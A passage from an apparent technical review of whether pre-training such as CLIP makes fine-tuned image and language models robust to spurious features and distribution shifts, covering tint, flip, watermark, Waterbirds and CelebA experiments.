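A model with u = 95% and s = 65% has a reference accuracy of 80%. Suppose a second model has the same reference accuracy but s = 70%, which would give it about five points of effective robustness if the first model lies on the line. Its u must then be 90%. A model can therefore rise above the line only by doing worse than the baseline on images whose tint matches their class. Fine-tuning rewards accuracy on the reference data as a whole, and neither the training loss nor the choice of learning rate favours this trade-off.

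The same reasoning applies to label shift. Reference accuracy is 0.8 times the accuracy on common classes plus 0.2 times the accuracy on rare ones, and the shift swaps these weights. To gain three points of effective robustness, a model would have to be four points more accurate on the rare classes and one point less accurate on the common ones than a baseline with the same reference accuracy.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues draw their conclusion about pre-trained models in general, and their reported averages cover both CLIP and AugReg. If only CLIP had gained on unseen tints and flips, its training on captions might have explained the improvement. Including AugReg makes the starting weights a more plausible explanation than anything peculiar to CLIP, although two networks are a small sample.

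### Stronger biases

The 50% share of class-specific tints was arbitrary, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried other shares. Average effective robustness stayed near zero except when 90% of the reference images had the tint of their class. At that share, the pre-trained models did somewhat better than the baseline.

This fits their expectation for shifts that are nearly out-of-support. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class. At a share of 50%, about 640 of them have a random tint, but at 90% only 128 do. Even at 50%, the boundary between in-support and out-of-support is blurred. If there are 1,000 possible colours, 640 random tints give each class, on average, less than one image in any particular wrong colour. The shift counts as in-support only because a model can treat "a goldfish in some odd colour" as one familiar kind of image.

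How effective robustness is calculated may also contribute to the exception. With a share of 90%, reference accuracy is 0.9u + 0.1s, so a model that is five points better than the baseline on randomly tinted images matches the baseline's reference accuracy if it is only 0.56 points worse on class-tinted ones. With a share of 50%, it had to be five points worse. A small difference in how the tint affects two models can therefore produce a much larger effective robustness when the bias is strong.

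For label shift, making the rare classes rarer did not help the pre-trained models. When the rare half of the classes supplied 10% or 15% of the images, the models' effective robustness was slightly negative. The baseline accuracies no longer followed a strong linear trend in these cases, so the negative values don't mean much.

### Gentler fine-tuning

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also checked whether their fine-tuning settings had caused the result. For both the spurious tint and the flip, they took the CLIP model that starts from zero-shot weights and varied the learning rate, the number of epochs, the batch size (how many images the model processes per step) and the weight decay (how strongly training shrinks the weights).

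On the spurious tint, fine-tuning with a low learning rate or for a small number of epochs left the model close to its zero-shot start and preserved substantial effective robustness. Substantial effective robustness was therefore possible on this tint, so the near-zero effective robustness in the main result can't be explained by the tint doing too little harm.

However, the lightly fine-tuned models were generally less accurate on both the shifted and the reference images. The tests therefore provide little evidence that light fine-tuning remedies reliance on a spurious feature, at least one this strong.

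In the flipped-image experiment, batch size had the largest effect on robustness, while the learning rate and number of epochs mainly changed overall accuracy. The theorem does not explain the effect of batch size.

### Weak points of the design

All the networks had the same architecture and the same fairly small size, so the experiments can't show whether a larger CLIP model would resist the spurious tint. The theorem gives a reason to doubt that it would, since size doesn't change which features help a model fit the fine-tuning data.

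The baseline for each shift came from a single training run. Repeating the fine-tuning four times shows how much the pre-trained models vary, but a second baseline run might have given a slightly different line. Fine-tuned CLIP models also tend to be more accurate than a ViT-B/32 trained from scratch on ImageNet, so the line was probably extrapolated beyond the accuracies used to fit it. Neither problem is likely to explain the large gains on unseen tints and flips, but both matter more for the other two shifts, where an effect described as "close to zero" could be a small gain or loss.

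The tint is an unusual spurious feature because it covers the whole image, has the same strength everywhere and is unrelated to the object. Many real spurious features, such as the chest tubes in X-rays of collapsed lungs, occupy part of the image and vary in appearance. A network trained from scratch might have trouble finding such a cue, whereas a pre-trained network might find it easily, in which case pre-training could reduce robustness. Pre-training could instead improve robustness if the object were much easier to recognise than the cue. The tint experiments can't distinguish these possibilities, so tests with other cues are needed.

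### Watermarks on cartons

ImageNet itself contains a more natural cue. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) noticed in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that many training photos of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, often the name of a carton factory, but none of the validation photos of cartons do. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet recognised 48% of the validation cartons, compared with 76% of all validation images.

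Li and colleagues measured how much models rely on the watermark by putting a transparent one on every validation image, and called the result ImageNet-W. The new watermark repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut", since the presence of a watermark mattered more than its wording. A model that uses the watermark as a sign of cartons should recognise more cartons on ImageNet-W and fewer images overall. Nearly every model did both. The table gives results for two sizes of vision transformer and for the ResNet-50.

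| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Change with watermark, all classes (points) | Change with watermark, cartons (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 |
| ViT-B/32, trained on ImageNet | 75.9% | −8.7 | +34 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, fine-tuned (uniform soup) | 79.9% | −7.9 | +24 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, fine-tuned (greedy soup) | 81.0% | −6.5 | +16 |
| ViT-L/16, trained on ImageNet | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 |
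| CLIP ViT-L/14, zero-shot | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 |

A soup is a model whose weights are the average of several fine-tuned copies. The uniform soup averages all the copies, and the greedy soup includes only those that improve accuracy on held-out data.

The ViT-B/32 rows give the most direct comparison, because the fine-tuned CLIP models saw the same watermarked cartons as the model trained on ImageNet alone. The CLIP models lost 0.8 and 2.2 points less when the watermark appeared. This is a small benefit at most, and weight averaging may have produced part of it.

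CLIP's apparent advantage in the carton column is weak evidence, because ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class and the difference between +34 and +24 is five photos. Li and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNet-V2, which has only ten carton photos, and the order reversed, with the model trained from scratch gaining 30 points on cartons and the two soups gaining 60 and 50. Over all ImageNet-V2 classes, the model trained from scratch lost 8.5 points and the soups lost 8.6 and 7.4. On this evidence, pre-training did little or nothing to stop fine-tuned CLIP from learning the watermark.

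A small benefit would also be consistent with the tint experiments. Watermarked goldfish are probably very rare in ImageNet's training set, so ImageNet-W resembles the spurious tint with a share of 90% or more. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found some effect in that case too.

In the table, the ResNet-50 and the ViT-B/32 trained on ImageNet have almost the same accuracy, yet the watermark lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by 18 points more. That is several times the difference between either soup and the ViT-B/32 trained from scratch. If the baseline had been a ResNet-50, CLIP's pre-training would have seemed to prevent most of the drop. Cohen-Wang and colleagues avoided this mistake by comparing models of one architecture, though this doesn't show how their results would look for a ResNet.

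Zero-shot CLIP was not trained on ImageNet's cartons, but adding a watermark still made it more likely to recognise them. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a public collection of web images and captions that others have used to train CLIP models, so CLIP may well have learned this shortcut in pre-training. *SwordBench* (2026) uses the names of other classes as watermarks, such as "church" on a photo of something else. It suggests that CLIP and SigLIP, a similar model from Google, learn to respond to written hints because they train on text, whereas DINOv2, which trains only on images, does not.

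### A watermark learned before fine-tuning

One experiment seems to show that CLIP-style training helps a lot against a spurious feature. In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, Palepu and Beam (2022) assigned a symbol to each of five diagnoses and added the symbols to chest X-rays. In the biased training set, 81% of the images showed the symbols for the diagnoses that were present, 9% showed the symbols for those that were absent, and 10% had no symbols. They trained one network CLIP-style on these images and the radiologists' reports, and another with the same architecture on the images and the diagnoses instead of the reports. They then fine-tuned both on X-rays without symbols, using 1% of another collection of about 224,000.

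In the hardest test, Palepu and Beam put each symbol only on images of patients without the diagnosis. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive image higher than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and a value near zero means that the model almost always scores the negative image higher.

| Test of models trained on images with symbols | CLIP-style training | Training on diagnoses |
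|---|---|---|
| Misleading symbols, before fine-tuning | 0.165 | 0.001 |
| Misleading symbols, after fine-tuning | 0.648 | 0.012 |
| No symbols, after fine-tuning | 0.804 | 0.814 |

The CLIP-style network relied far less on the symbols than the other network did, though the two performed about equally well on ordinary X-rays. Palepu and Beam attribute the lower reliance to the reports, which contain much more than five yes-or-no answers and so weaken the link between a symbol and what the network has to predict.

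But in the X-ray experiment the bias was in the first stage of training and the fine-tuning data were clean, while the spurious tint experiment had the reverse order. The X-ray result is about how easily clean data can remove a shortcut that a model already has. It gives no reason to expect that CLIP would ignore a shortcut in its fine-tuning data. The first row of the table suggests the opposite, since the CLIP-style network also learned to follow the symbols while training on biased images, and its 0.165 is far below chance.

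The output layers may also be a simpler explanation for part of the difference after fine-tuning. The CLIP-style network received a new output layer, while the other network kept the one it had learned on the biased images. That layer already mapped symbols to diagnoses, and the small learning rate used in fine-tuning may have left it largely intact. Replacing the output layer in both networks would have made the comparison fairer.

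Two studies of networks pre-trained on ImageNet, without captions, also report less reliance on artificial or simple cues. *ModelDiff* (2022) examines classifiers for Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land and water backgrounds. Adding a small yellow square to the test image raised the estimated probability of "landbird" by 12% in models trained from scratch and lowered it in pre-trained ones. A human face in the background raised the pre-trained models' confidence in "landbird" by up to 4% but had no significant effect on the models trained from scratch. Pre-training therefore seems to have removed one unwanted sensitivity and added another.

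*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) uses photos of cats and dogs in which the animal's colour is correlated with its species. A small network trained from scratch relied on colour, while the same network pre-trained on ImageNet relied more on species. This apparent exception to the rule that pre-training doesn't help with spurious features may reflect the many labelled cats and dogs in ImageNet, from which the network had already learned much of the task. Ordinary pre-training data would rarely match a developer's task so well. An improvement of this kind may also disappear when one compares models at equal reference accuracy, as effective robustness requires.

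### Changes of colour

CLIP is still sensitive to colour, despite its success on unseen tints. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) tests a zero-shot CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder on 37 kinds of fruit and vegetable. Accuracy was 81.0% on the standard test photos and 51.3% on a set in which the produce had other colours. A yellow eggplant, for instance, shifted the model's predictions towards other yellow things such as lemons. Text descriptions with better-chosen attributes raised both accuracies by about four points, so the gap did not narrow.

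The alteration itself explains part of the difference from the tint experiments. A 25% tint keeps three quarters of the original colour contrast and affects the background as much as the object, so a purple eggplant still looks more purple than the table it is lying on. Making the eggplant yellow removes that clue. Colour is also a reliable clue to the fruit in most web photos, so it is sensible to learn in pre-training, but the fruit test selects cases where it fails. The test has no baseline trained from scratch, so it doesn't show whether CLIP is more or less sensitive to colour than other models at the same accuracy.

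CLIP has trouble matching colours to the right parts of an image. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) reports that CLIP usually named the colour of brightly coloured objects correctly, but tended to give the background colour for white, grey or black ones. CLIP is therefore unlikely to identify a tint as covering the whole photo and correct for it. Its tolerance of tints more probably comes from recognising shapes and textures, or from training on many web photos with filters and coloured lighting.

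A medical example is closer to a naturally occurring spurious tint. *From What to How* (2025) examines WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for skin lesions. Linear classifiers on top of its representations learned to detect melanoma from 3,629 images of melanoma and 4,000 of other lesions. They performed worse when the amount of red in the test images changed, because red was among the features they relied on. Freezing the image encoder and training only the classifiers on the labels did not prevent this, because CLIP's representation contains colour and a linear classifier can use any feature that the representation contains.

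### Rotations and flips

Anis, Ali and Sarfraz (2025), in *On the Limitations of Vision-Language Models in Understanding Image Transforms*, tested whether CLIP and SigLIP could identify 24 alterations to captioned photos, including rotations, upside-down flips and a slight change of hue. Given 27 descriptions to choose from, the three CLIP models picked the right one 3.5% to 3.6% of the time, compared with 3.7% for random guessing.

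In another test, each photo's caption was extended with a description of the alteration, such as a remark that the image was less sharp. The altered photo should match the extended caption better than the original photo does, but with CLIP it did so in only 41% to 43% of cases, which is worse than chance. CLIP did score above 98% when it had to choose between the plain and extended captions for an altered photo. But a general preference for longer captions would produce the same score, and the other two results make that explanation more likely.

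Anis and colleagues argue that CLIP has become so insensitive to such alterations that its representations no longer encode them. If so, that would explain the good results on the flip shift, since an upside-down dog would have much the same representation as an upright one. But the evidence is indirect. Rotating an image may change its representation considerably, and CLIP may fail to name the rotation simply because web captions seldom mention one.

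*Embedding Shift Dissection on CLIP* (2025) examines how altering an image affects CLIP's representations, using the same ViT-B/32 architecture as Cohen-Wang and colleagues. The representations moved very little when brightness and contrast changed or when the photo was mirrored left to right. The model's attention maps, which indicate the parts of the image it uses, changed most under added noise and also changed a lot under blur and under a combination of shifting, scaling and rotating. Mirrored photos look natural and must be common on the web, whereas strongly rotated ones are much rarer, so these results fit the idea that CLIP is robust to the kinds of variation present in its pre-training data.

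In *RotBench* (2025), several chat models that accept images, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly identified upside-down photos as upside down more than 70% of the time. However, accuracy on the flip shift measures whether a model recognises what a photo depicts, which is a separate ability from recognising its orientation. Fine-tuned CLIP was more accurate than its baseline on the flip shift, but upside-down photos may still be harder for it to classify than upright ones.

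## Natural images and rare groups after fine-tuning

Tints and flips change one known property of a photo, while natural test sets differ from ImageNet in many ways at once. This makes it harder to say why a model fails on natural test sets, but they are closer to what developers face. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used such sets to compare 78 networks trained from scratch on ImageNet with 55 networks pre-trained on other data and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, all from the public library PyTorch Image Models. They fitted the line for effective robustness to the networks trained from scratch.

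On ImageNet Sketch, a set of about 51,000 drawings of ImageNet's classes, some of the pre-trained networks were well above the line. On ImageNet-V2, none exceeded it by more than 1.80 points, and that figure probably includes some luck because it is the best of 55 results. The pre-trained networks had various architectures and had learned from labels or captions. The largest had a billion parameters and had trained on two billion image-text pairs, so a lack of scale probably doesn't explain the small gains on ImageNet-V2.

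### Dividing natural test sets

ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-V2 contain different pictures, so the contrast between them could have many causes. For a more direct test, Cohen-Wang and colleagues divided both datasets and ImageNet-R into an in-support split of images that could pass for ImageNet photos and an out-of-support split of the rest.

To identify out-of-support images, they estimated the ratio p_ref(x)/p_shift(x), where p_ref(x) is the probability density of an image x under the ImageNet distribution and p_shift(x) is its density under the shifted distribution. A ratio of 0.2 means the image is five times as likely in the shifted set as in ImageNet. Ideally, they would have counted images with a very low p_ref(x) as out-of-support, but densities are hard to estimate for images.

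Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimated the ratio with a classifier. For each shifted set, they mixed its images with 100,000 from ImageNet and fine-tuned a large CLIP model (ViT-L/14) to tell the two sources apart. They repeated this ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the shifted set each time, so that no classifier scored an image from its own training data. Because large networks are often overconfident, the researchers also multiplied the classifier's raw output by a constant that made its probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, about 10% of the images given a 10% probability of coming from ImageNet should actually come from it.

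Bayes' rule turns these probabilities into the ratio. For an image x in the mixture,

p(ref | x) = p_ref(x) · p(ref) / p(x) and p(shift | x) = p_shift(x) · p(shift) / p(x),

where p(ref) and p(shift) are the shares of the two sources. Dividing one equation by the other removes p(x), and rearranging gives

p_ref(x)/p_shift(x) = [p(ref | x) / p(shift | x)] · [p(shift) / p(ref)].

The last factor corrects for the unequal numbers of images. For ImageNet Sketch it is 50,889/100,000, or 0.509. If the classifier gives a drawing a 10% probability of coming from ImageNet, the ratio is (0.1/0.9) × 0.509, or about 0.057. Cohen-Wang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.2, so this drawing is out-of-support. A drawing needs a probability of at least 28% to count as in-support. An ImageNet-V2 image needs at least 67%, because that dataset has only 10,000 images.

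| Test set | In-support images | Out-of-support images | Average effective robustness, in-support | Average effective robustness, out-of-support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,920 | 8,080 | Very small | Very small |
| ImageNet Sketch | 162 | 50,727 | Small | Large |
| ImageNet-R | 588 | 29,412 | Small | Large |

The results for ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R fit the expectation that pre-training helps mainly with unfamiliar kinds of image. But the out-of-support splits are also harder, which leaves more room for improvement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured each image's difficulty as the share of baseline networks that got it wrong, and reweighted the out-of-support images to match the difficulty of the in-support ones. For example, if images that 10% of the baselines got wrong were three times as common in the in-support split, each such image in the out-of-support split would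 count three times. Reweighting lowered the effective robustness on the out-of-support splits, but for ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R it remained much higher than on the in-support splits.

### How far to trust the splits

The contrast between the splits depends on only 750 in-support images, because ImageNet-V2 shows no contrast. With 162 drawings, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about seven points. Averaging over 55 networks doesn't remove this error, because every network is tested on the same drawings. Some of it cancels, though, because the baselines are tested on them too. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings, and ImageNet-Vid-Robust, which consists of video frames. They left both out because fewer than 50 images in each counted as in-support.

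The choice of classifier could favour pre-trained networks, because it was a CLIP model and so were some of the 55 networks under test. CLIP may distinguish a drawing from a photo partly because it learned about drawing styles in pre-training. An image could then end up in the out-of-support split for the same reason that CLIP classifies it well. However, the in-support images from ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R look more like photographs than the out-of-support ones, so the classifier evidently picked up a real visual difference.

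More basically, a low ratio doesn't imply a low density. Suppose close-ups make up 1% of ImageNet and 10% of a shifted set. Their ratio is 0.1, so they count as out-of-support, even though ImageNet's training set would contain about 12,800 of them. Conversely, an image extremely rare in both distributions can have a ratio near one and count as in-support.

This may explain why pre-training gives no benefit on ImageNet-V2, where 81% of the images are out-of-support but look much like the in-support ones. Each of these out-of-support images is less than 0.2 times as likely in ImageNet as in ImageNet-V2, so such images could still make up as much as 16% (0.2 × 81%) of ImageNet. Many may therefore resemble images that a network trained on ImageNet has already seen, which would leave pre-training little to add.

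Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead suggest that ImageNet-V2 lowers accuracy mainly because it contains more hard examples, as its creators proposed, rather than because its images are unfamiliar. This is plausible, but it means that knowing an image is out-of-support is not enough to predict that pre-training will help. Their rule of thumb is that pre-training can help with extrapolation but not with dataset biases, so it gives a firm prediction only for dataset biases.

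Work on other natural shifts also suggests that a benefit is not guaranteed. Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, adapted models to small sets of wildlife photos and tissue slides, then tested them on images from other cameras and hospitals. With about 1,400 to 30,000 training images, a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet without labels did better than a CLIP model of the same architecture on both familiar and new locations. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, fine-tuned models on various related but distinct tasks and found that large pre-training datasets did not always make the fine-tuned models robust.

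### Waterbirds

The best-known evidence against the second half of the rule comes from Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of photos and pasted onto scenes of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the training set has 4,795 images.

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. A model that used only the background would correctly classify 95% of the training images, 50% of the test images and none of those in the two rare groups. All four combinations of bird and background occur in training, so the shift is in-support, and pre-training should not help.

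Yet it seems to help a great deal. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, compared networks pre-trained on the usual 1.3 million ImageNet images with similar ones pre-trained on the 12.8 million images of ImageNet-21k. They fine-tuned the networks on Waterbirds without protection against the bias. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Network | 1.3 million images | 12.8 million images |
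|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, base | 44.6% | 89.3% |
| Vision transformer, small | 46.7% | 85.5% |
| Vision transformer, tiny | 41.8% | 71.7% |
| Convolutional network, 211 million parameters | 60.3% | 80.5% |
| Convolutional network, 42.5 million parameters | 64.9% | 77.5% |
| Convolutional network, 23.5 million parameters | 63.5% | 75.1% |

The transformers' training differed in more than the amount of data, and these other differences may explain part of the gap in the first three rows. But the convolutional networks, an older design that builds up an image from small local patterns, also improved.

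Ghosal and colleagues also pasted the same birds onto both backgrounds and counted how often a network kept a correct answer when the background changed. The base transformer kept its answer for 93.9% of those birds after the larger pre-training and 71.9% after the smaller one. This is direct evidence that it relied less on the background after the larger pre-training.

Mehta, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *You Only Need a Good Embeddings Extractor to Fix Spurious Correlations*, reached 90.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without fine-tuning a network on it. They trained only a linear classifier on the features of a very large transformer, which had been pre-trained on photos with hashtags and then on ImageNet. The same procedure with a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet gave 69.7%. These results don't show what happens under full fine-tuning. Mehta and colleagues also chose their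 training settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which favours robust classifiers. Linear classifiers on the same frozen features can have drastically different worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds, according to *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023).

### Networks that already know the birds

The improvement on Waterbirds may come from knowledge of birds. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) took a large convolutional network pre-trained on ImageNet-22k, the larger ImageNet collection, and trained only its last layer, on held-out images with equal numbers from each of the four groups. Worst-group accuracy was 94.0%, compared with 94.3% when they fine-tuned the whole network on Waterbirds before training the last layer.

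The network had thus learned almost all the features for telling the birds apart before it was trained on any Waterbirds images. Izmailov and colleagues point out that the larger ImageNet collection includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes, and they advise against using Waterbirds as a main measure of feature learning, especially for models with large-scale pre-training. Mehta and colleagues' results support this advice, since extra training on ImageNet raised their largest transformer's worst-group accuracy from 82.1% to 90.1%.

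Better knowledge of birds can reduce a model's reliance on the background without any specific protection against bias. Suppose that, as in the logistic regression with a spurious tint, a model has two independent clues and weights each by the log odds that it is right. The background is right 95% of the time, so its weight is ln 19, or 2.94. If the model recognises the type of bird correctly 80% of the time, that clue has a weight of ln 4, or 1.39, and the model follows the background whenever the two disagree. If pre-training raises the model's accuracy on birds to 99%, the weight becomes ln 99, or 4.60, and the model follows the bird instead.

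Theorem 4.1 doesn't rule out this kind of improvement, because it holds the features fixed and changes only the starting weights. The spurious tint on ImageNet was a less favourable case because telling 1,000 classes apart is harder than telling two types of bird apart, so a tint that reveals the class remains useful even to a network with good features.

Part of this improvement would not count as effective robustness, because it comes with higher reference accuracy. In Waterbirds, 95% of the training images have the usual background, so a model with 99% reference accuracy must classify at least 80% of the rare-group images correctly, even if all its mistakes are on those images. High worst-group accuracy may therefore reflect little more than high reference accuracy.

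The measure is unreliable here because reference and worst-group accuracies do not always follow a single line. They did not for the 78 networks that Izmailov and colleagues trained on Waterbirds. Many of these networks had a worst-group accuracy of about 20%, regardless of their reference accuracy.

The published comparisons are also weaker evidence about the effect of pre-training itself than they appear. Ghosal and colleagues compare larger with smaller pre-training. Mehta and colleagues report 72% worst-group accuracy for "standard training from scratch" in their abstract, but their results table lists that network as pre-trained on ImageNet. Izmailov and colleagues did include randomly initialised networks, which did poorly on Waterbirds even after the last layer was trained on balanced data. Such a network may simply fail to learn what the birds look like from fewer than 5,000 images.

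These results also may not carry over to CLIP, because the networks that did well had learned from labels or hashtags. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) compares six pre-trained models on Waterbirds and finds that CLIP has the lowest worst-group accuracy (50.7%) and DINOv2 the highest (96.7%). *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) finds that removing background concepts from CLIP's representations improves worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6%, which suggests that classifiers built on CLIP use the background.

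### A few counterexamples

Another explanation for the Waterbirds results is that pre-trained models learn more from the rare training images that contradict a spurious feature. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) argued for this explanation using language models in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. One of their tasks was to decide whether one sentence implies another. In MNLI, a training set of 393,000 sentence pairs, the answer is usually yes when the first sentence contains all the words of the second. A model that relies on this pattern will wrongly conclude that "The lawyer who met the judge resigned" implies "The judge resigned".

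Tu and colleagues tested models on a set of such misleading pairs, where guessing gives 50%. The language model BERT scored 49.9% when trained from scratch and 62.5% when pre-trained and then fine-tuned. RoBERTa-large, a larger model with ten times as much pre-training text, scored 77.1%. The pre-trained models were also much better on ordinary pairs, so the gains in effective robustness would probably be smaller than these.

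The training data contained 727 pairs like the misleading ones, or about 0.2% of the total. To find out whether the models depended on such counterexamples, Tu and colleagues removed pairs from the training data, starting with those that shared the most words. After they removed 6.4% of the data, most pre-trained models performed close to chance, like the models trained from scratch. Removing the same number of random pairs did not have this effect.

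The number of counterexamples a model needs depends on what it has to learn from them. In a second task, models had to recognise that two questions with the same words in a different order can mean different things. The training set had 247 counterexamples, and pre-training gave little or no benefit. When Tu and colleagues trained the models directly on nearly 12,000 difficult pairs from each task, accuracy quickly reached 100% on the first task but only about 90% on the second.

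Ghosal and colleagues ran a similar test on images by removing some of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land. Removing 90% of them, about 1% of the training set, brought a convolutional network's accuracy on the worst group close to chance. A small vision transformer's accuracy also declined steadily, but by less.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) goes further and removes both rare groups from the training data. Worst-group accuracy was then 38.4%, compared with 68.8% for Izmailov and colleagues' ResNet-50 after ordinary training on all the Waterbirds images. The networks can evidently recognise birds even when they rely on backgrounds, because classifiers trained on the original images scored close to 94% on their worst group on test images without backgrounds.

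Longer fine-tuning helped the rare cases in both studies. BERT's accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs levelled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on the misleading ones rose until about the tenth. For a vision transformer on Waterbirds, average accuracy stopped rising after 30 passes and accuracy on the rare groups after 50. Both models fit the rare training examples more slowly than the common ones. In the logistic regression with a spurious tint, longer training had the opposite effect because the tint was the more reliable clue. In Waterbirds the bird always determines the label, so a model can keep improving by learning to recognise the exceptions.

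Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider these findings consistent with their view, and they explain the exception for very strong spurious tints the same way, as extrapolation from a few counterexamples.

But "extrapolation" is a doubtful word for it. Tu and colleagues write that pre-training does not enable extrapolation to unseen patterns, and their models lost their advantage when there were no counterexamples. If extrapolation explained the advantage, it should have been greatest then. The unseen tint is a different case because nothing in the fine-tuning data encouraged a model to use tints as clues, whereas a perfect spurious correlation encourages a model to use the shortcut and no training example contradicts it. Pre-training may therefore help with a feature that is new and harmless in the fine-tuning data, but fail when that feature predicts every label.

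### Blond men in CelebA

Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/32 on all of CelebA to tell blond from non-blond hair, starting from zero-shot weights. As a baseline, they trained 100 ResNets from scratch on random subsets ranging from 5% of the data to all of it. They chose the training settings by accuracy averaged equally over blond and non-blond faces, because it tracks worst-group accuracy better than ordinary accuracy does. Even with this favourable choice, the fine-tuned CLIP model had very little effective robustness.

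The baseline and the CLIP model have different architectures, which weakens the comparison because architecture alone made a large difference to how much ImageNet networks relied on a watermark. A disadvantage of the ViT-B/32 could hide a small benefit from CLIP's pre-training. But Izmailov and colleagues found a similar limit across many architectures. None of their 78 networks exceeded 51% worst-group accuracy on CelebA after ordinary training. The best was a ResNet-101 pre-trained on the standard ImageNet, ahead of a much larger network with higher average accuracy.

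The networks did contain information about hair. Izmailov and colleagues reached 88.3% by freezing the features of a large pre-trained network and training only the last layer on balanced data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' CLIP model also became much more robust after fine-tuning on 64 images in which gender did not predict hair colour.

A likely reason for the difference between CelebA and Waterbirds is that hair colour is often ambiguous. If a shade of hair is ten times as common among blond people as among others, and 24% of women are blond, the odds that a woman with that shade is blond are 0.24/0.76 × 10, a probability of 76%. With 2% of men blond, the odds for a man with the same shade are 0.02/0.98 × 10, a probability of 17%. The most accurate rule for the reference data is therefore to label the woman blond and the man non-blond. Even with better features, using gender still improves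 accuracy as long as some shades remain ambiguous, whereas a bird's species determines whether it is a waterbird.

Ghosal and colleagues' best transformer had a worst-group accuracy of 94.1% on CelebA, which may seem to contradict this, but the largest group of counterexamples in their training set was far from rare. The task was to recognise grey hair, and 802 of the 4,010 grey-haired people in the set were women. Even their smallest network reached 88.6%. All the networks had large-scale pre-training, so the comparison doesn't show how much pre-training contributed.

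### Telling the explanations apart

Pre-training might make models generally less reliant on spurious features, or it might only help them learn from a few counterexamples. Varying the number of counterexamples could distinguish between these possibilities.

| Counterexamples in the fine-tuning data | If pre-training reduces reliance in general | If it only helps with few counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
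| None | Pre-trained models do better | No difference |
| Few | Pre-trained models do better | Pre-trained models do better |
| Many | Pre-trained models do better | No difference |

The results fit the last column better. Pre-trained language models lost their advantage without counterexamples, and pre-trained image models gained nothing on the spurious tint when half the training images had random tints. But these results come from different tasks and measures, and no experiment here covers all three rows for CLIP.

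A cleaner experiment would fine-tune CLIP on one dataset, varying the number of counterexamples from zero upwards while keeping the total number of images fixed. It would compare CLIP with networks of the same architecture trained from scratch, using enough data for them to match CLIP's reference accuracy. CLIP shouldn't already know the classes well, because its knowledge of the task could again be mistaken for resistance to bias. Repeating the experiment with clear and ambiguous classes would test whether ambiguity explains the difference between birds and hair.

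Effective robustness may not work at the extremes of such an experiment, where the baseline models may no longer follow a line. Ghosal and colleagues' test, which places the same bird on two backgrounds, avoids this problem by measuring reliance on the background directly. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) uses another measure, comparing a trained classifier's weights with the representations of words to find words that are unrelated to any class but close to the weights for one of them. This method needs no counterexamples, and it showed that spurious correlations persisted under full fine-tuning and across different pre-trained models.

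Researchers still treat the problem as unsolved for large pre-trained models. *Project Probe Aggregate Efficient Fine Tuning for Group Robustness* (2025) describes several fine-tuning methods designed to protect rare groups and adds one that changes only a small part of the model.

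## Experiments that change the pre-training data

Fine-tuned CLIP models performed well on unseen tints, upside-down photos and drawings, although their fine-tuning data contained few or no such images. This may be because CLIP learned features that extrapolate to new kinds of image, or because its web training data already included such images. OpenAI's training data is proprietary, so several groups have trained their own CLIP models on data they could alter. They mostly tested these models zero-shot, which shows how robust the models are after pre-training but not how much of that robustness remains after fine-tuning.

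### Captions, loss and data

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes of its robustness: the size of the training set, the kinds of images in it, the captions, the text descriptions used at test time, and the contrastive loss that matches images with captions.

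To isolate the effect of captions, one study recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training photos. It trained one network CLIP-style on the photos and this text, and another as an ordinary classifier on the same photos and their labels. On most shifted test sets, both kinds of model had roughly the same accuracy for a given ImageNet accuracy, and neither came close to the effective robustness of OpenAI's models. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

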